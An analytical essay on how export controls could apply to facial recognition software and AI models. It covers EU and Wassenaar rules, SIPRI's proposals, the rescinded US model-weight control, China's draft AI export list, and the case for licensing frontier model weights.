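Facial recognition software needs an export licence if its makers developed it specifically for equipment on the munitions list. A version of SAFR adapted for a listed military drone would probably need one, but a version that opens office doors would not. The military catch-all can cover unlisted software, but only for embargoed destinations. Wassenaar defines military end use as use together with an item on the exporting state's military list, a definition that does not easily fit a police force running software on street cameras.

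The EU has another catch-all, but its narrow scope limits how far it can fill this gap. Since 2021, the EU's dual-use regulation has allowed authorities to require a licence for unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The item must be "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunication systems. EU guidelines from October 2024 add that covert surveillance must be the main purpose of the design, and that surveillance is covert only when people cannot objectively expect it.

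The guidelines also exclude surveillance cameras. The catch-all therefore does not cover a system that identifies everyone at a protest through visible street cameras, even if the government plans to arrest them. It might still apply to facial recognition that uses data extracted from telecommunication systems, such as a tool that searches intercepted messages for photographs of a particular person.

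While the EU was revising the regulation, the European Commission proposed widening the definition to include "biometrics", which would have made it possible to control facial recognition. Industry and member states worried about the effect on European companies, and the final text left the word out.

The United States considered adding an entry to its control list instead. In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed controls on facial recognition systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", together with related software, technology and components. It wanted to stop foreign police and security agencies from using them to violate human rights. The US already controlled some crime control equipment unilaterally for human rights reasons, and had done so since the 1970s.

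The American wording would not have covered phone unlocking, but it left some hard cases, such as a system designed to scan crowds at a football stadium that a police force could also buy. The department took comments until September 2024. By November 2025, Bromley and Maletta had seen no evidence that it had approved the proposal.

### Brockmann's options

In SIPRI's March 2026 backgrounder, Brockmann suggests that states set out which end uses of AI should trigger controls, and which should trigger especially strict ones. His example is integration into fully autonomous weapons. Officials already have clear guidance to refuse exports for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. For conventional arms, the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty gives its parties criteria for assessing the risk of grave violations, but no agreement specifies which military uses of AI are too dangerous.

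With a published list of end uses, exporters would know what to ask their customers, and refusals could be more consistent. States have argued about autonomous weapons for years, so an international list seems unlikely soon, but one government could publish its own.

Brockmann also wants guidance on when algorithms, data and models meet the "required" and "specially designed or modified" tests. This is probably the easiest change, because it needs no new list entry and no foreign government's consent. An authority could say, for instance, whether it treats model weights as software or as technology. But guidance only interprets existing law, so it cannot extend controls to a general-purpose model that fails those tests.

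Brockmann goes further by proposing new list entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition systems, either in Wassenaar or at EU level. If a facial recognition system were listed, a model specially designed for it could need a licence, as could training data "required" for the system's controlled performance. Brockmann also proposes adding parameters to the software and technology entries to make models and data easier to classify.

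He does not say what the parameters should be, which is the difficult part. A drafter might use the number of faces a system can search at once, or its error rate at a given distance. But an airport and a secret police force may want similar performance. Commercial products also improve quickly, so a threshold that covers only sensitive systems when officials write it could cover ordinary ones a few years later. The American approach of describing the system's purpose avoids this problem, but gives the exporter more room to argue about what the system is for.

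Finally, states could extend military end-use controls to high-risk destinations and buyers that are not under an arms embargo. Brockmann has in mind buyers who might divert or misuse a model, or use it in systematic and grave violations of human rights. Bromley and Maletta similarly suggest covering unlisted items that someone might build into military or security equipment. Including security equipment could extend the controls to the police.

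For general models, a wider end-use control would probably achieve more than new list entries, because nobody would have to define a dangerous model. It would still work only if the exporter or the authorities knew who the buyer was. If it covered too many buyers, exporters would also have to apply for licences for a lot of ordinary trade.

### The limits of licensing, and due diligence

Brockmann cautions that licensing every general-purpose model and data set would badly disrupt civilian AI and trade. He does not estimate the disruption, but his concern is reasonable because companies and researchers in different countries routinely exchange such files, and most licence applications would be for harmless uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement advises against listing general commercial items for a similar reason, and Bromley and Maletta expect this advice to be an obstacle to listing facial recognition.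 They also ask states to choose technical parameters that keep any new control feasible and proportionate.

Bromley and Maletta propose human rights due diligence for exports that remain uncontrolled. In this process, a company identifies the harm its business might do to people's rights, tries to prevent it, and accounts for what it has done. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) and guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development both recommend it. Neither document is binding, but some states have written similar duties into national law. The US State Department has also published guidance for sellers of surveillance products that are not subject to export controls. It mentions facial recognition and lists warning signs in a sale.

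Companies and governments disagree about whether these duties continue once an exporter has a licence. Some arms manufacturers say that the state that grants the licence is responsible for assessing the human rights risks. The EU's due diligence directive, as adopted in 2024, partly supports this view, because it excludes the distribution of export-controlled products after the authorities have approved the export. Austria, Ireland and Mexico have argued that a company's responsibilities continue regardless of the licence.

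This dispute does not affect most commercial AI, which needs no licence. Due diligence clearly applies there, but the company judges its own sale without needing official approval. Due diligence is therefore a weak substitute for a licence when the seller badly wants the contract. To strengthen it, Bromley and Maletta suggest that governments funding dual-use research could require recipients to carry out due diligence and have an internal compliance programme.

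### Who could adopt new controls

Wassenaar is the obvious place for a new entry, but SIPRI's June 2026 backgrounder reports that it has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022, mainly because of Russia's vetoes. The United States has also become less involved. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contact with foreign governments. Wassenaar still functions, though. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook summary covering 2025, notes that the regimes continued to make small updates to their lists and that a growing number of states have adopted controls that Russia blocked.

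The EU found a legal route for doing this together. In a January 2024 white paper, the European Commission had asked for a way to list items that most regime members supported but a few had blocked. It pointed to its power to amend the EU list by delegated act, a measure it adopts under authority given to it in the regulation, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*. The Commission used that power for the 2025 list, according to the European Studies Unit (2025) at the University of Liège.

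This precedent is of limited help for AI because the delegated act gets around a Russian veto but does not settle disagreements among EU member states. Every member state wanted quantum computers and semiconductor technology listed, and governments had already discussed both in Wassenaar. Facial recognition does not have that support, and some of the resistance to "biometrics" came from member states.

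The next update, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from a company that sells export control software, lists additions such as chipmaking equipment, integrated circuits and information security libraries. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) also mentions advanced computing circuits. Neither mentions an entry for AI models or facial recognition. The 2026 update followed the regimes' 2025 decisions, so a Wassenaar decision from December 2026 would normally reach the EU list in late 2027.

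A single EU country can act sooner by adding an item to its national list. The Commission publishes these lists together, most recently in July 2026, and other member states can then require licences for the same items, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). A government that wanted to control facial recognition could start with its national list, but exporters could face different rules in neighbouring countries until others followed.

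In the SIPRI backgrounder of June 2026, Bromley and Maletta warn states against acting alone to coerce or punish particular countries with export controls. They criticise the US for using its controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. China has restricted exports of critical minerals in response to American measures, and targeted Japan after the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan. Bromley and Maletta argue that such controls invite retaliation, bypass the technical discussions in which regime members work out what needs controlling, and put more pressure on licensing authorities that are already stretched.

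They advise the EU and middle powers such as Australia to keep coordinating controls and not to copy the US or China. They also suggest reviewing China's stalled applications to join Wassenaar and two other regimes, though they concede this would be very difficult at present.

The EU's 2025 additions fit this advice fairly well, since Wassenaar members had discussed them and exporters need a licence whatever the destination. Brockmann's wider end-use control fits less well because it would single out certain countries and buyers. A government could make it look less like a sanction by publishing its criteria, such as a record of diverting weapons, and applying them to its allies as well.

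### American and Chinese approaches

CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reached a conclusion about software similar to that in SIPRI's research. It advised the US government against new controls on general-purpose AI software and favoured controls on the equipment that makes advanced chips. Such equipment is easier to control because it is large, hard to reproduce and available from few suppliers, whereas anyone can copy a program at almost no cost. Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf's later proposal to rely on existing catch-all controls also avoids a general control on software.

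CSET's argument is strongest for software that developers publish and weaker for leading closed models, whose weights developers keep secret. Like the machines, these models come from only a few suppliers, but they are far easier to copy once someone has the weights.

In January 2025 the US government tried to control these models directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. It initially applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Unlike the tests that Brockmann examines, this threshold would have required exporters to count the computation used in training, regardless of the model's purpose.

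The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to the GAO, the US government's audit office. That month BIS announced that it would drop the rule, and its head told enforcement officials not to apply it, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule and stated that the government had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091, the control on model weights, among the provisions removed. The episode is poor evidence about whether a control on weights can work, because this one was never enforced and industry and US allies were objecting to a much larger package.

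BIS is still concerned about advanced models, arguing in its November 2026 rule that they could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-espionage. But it tries to reduce the danger by restricting the computing power needed to train and run them, which is closer to CSET's preference for controlling hardware.

China has since proposed controls on AI technology itself. Its draft of 16 October 2026 lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's report that month, "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry". The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would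 remain freely exportable.

The Chinese draft shows that a government can write a fairly wide control and still leave room for ordinary online services. Its reach in practice will depend on the final list and on how officials grant licences, and China's earlier controls give some reason for caution. In an April 2026 backgrounder for SIPRI, Maletta and Fei Su describe how importers of Chinese critical minerals had already faced long delays and demands for detailed information, including photographs of production lines. They also note that China criticises other countries' "abuse" of export controls at the United Nations while expanding its own.

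### The case for controlling frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, are the best candidates for a broader control. The existing tests can miss them even when they supply most of a dangerous capability, and a catch-all control applies only if someone suspects the end use. Once the weights are abroad, the recipient can copy and modify them without the developer's help, so the exporting government cannot undo a mistake.

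Such a control need not affect many exporters. Few companies train frontier models, and most of their customers use the models online without receiving the weights. A government could require a licence to send the weights of a closed frontier model abroad while allowing ordinary online access, much as the Chinese draft does for the technologies on its list.

Brockmann's warning about disruption does not apply to this proposal because it concerns controls on all widely applicable data and models. His 2026 backgrounder does not consider a threshold that would cover only a few of them. Wassenaar's advice about general commercial items is also less persuasive here, since a company that guards its model weights does not sell them as it would an ordinary component.

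A more serious difficulty, which Brockmann and colleagues raised in 2019, is that AI changes too fast for technical parameters to last. Training computation is a good example because developers learn to get the same capability from less of it, so a fixed threshold could miss dangerous newer models while still covering older, weaker ones. Wassenaar's consensus rule would make it hard to revise the threshold often. A national control would be easier to update, but buyers might turn to a supplier in another country.

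Licensing also does little against theft, because thieves would ignore the requirement. Governments would need to require developers to secure their weights, either as a condition of export licences or through separate rules. The American entry also covered only closed weights, so a developer could have avoided it by publishing the model for anyone to download.
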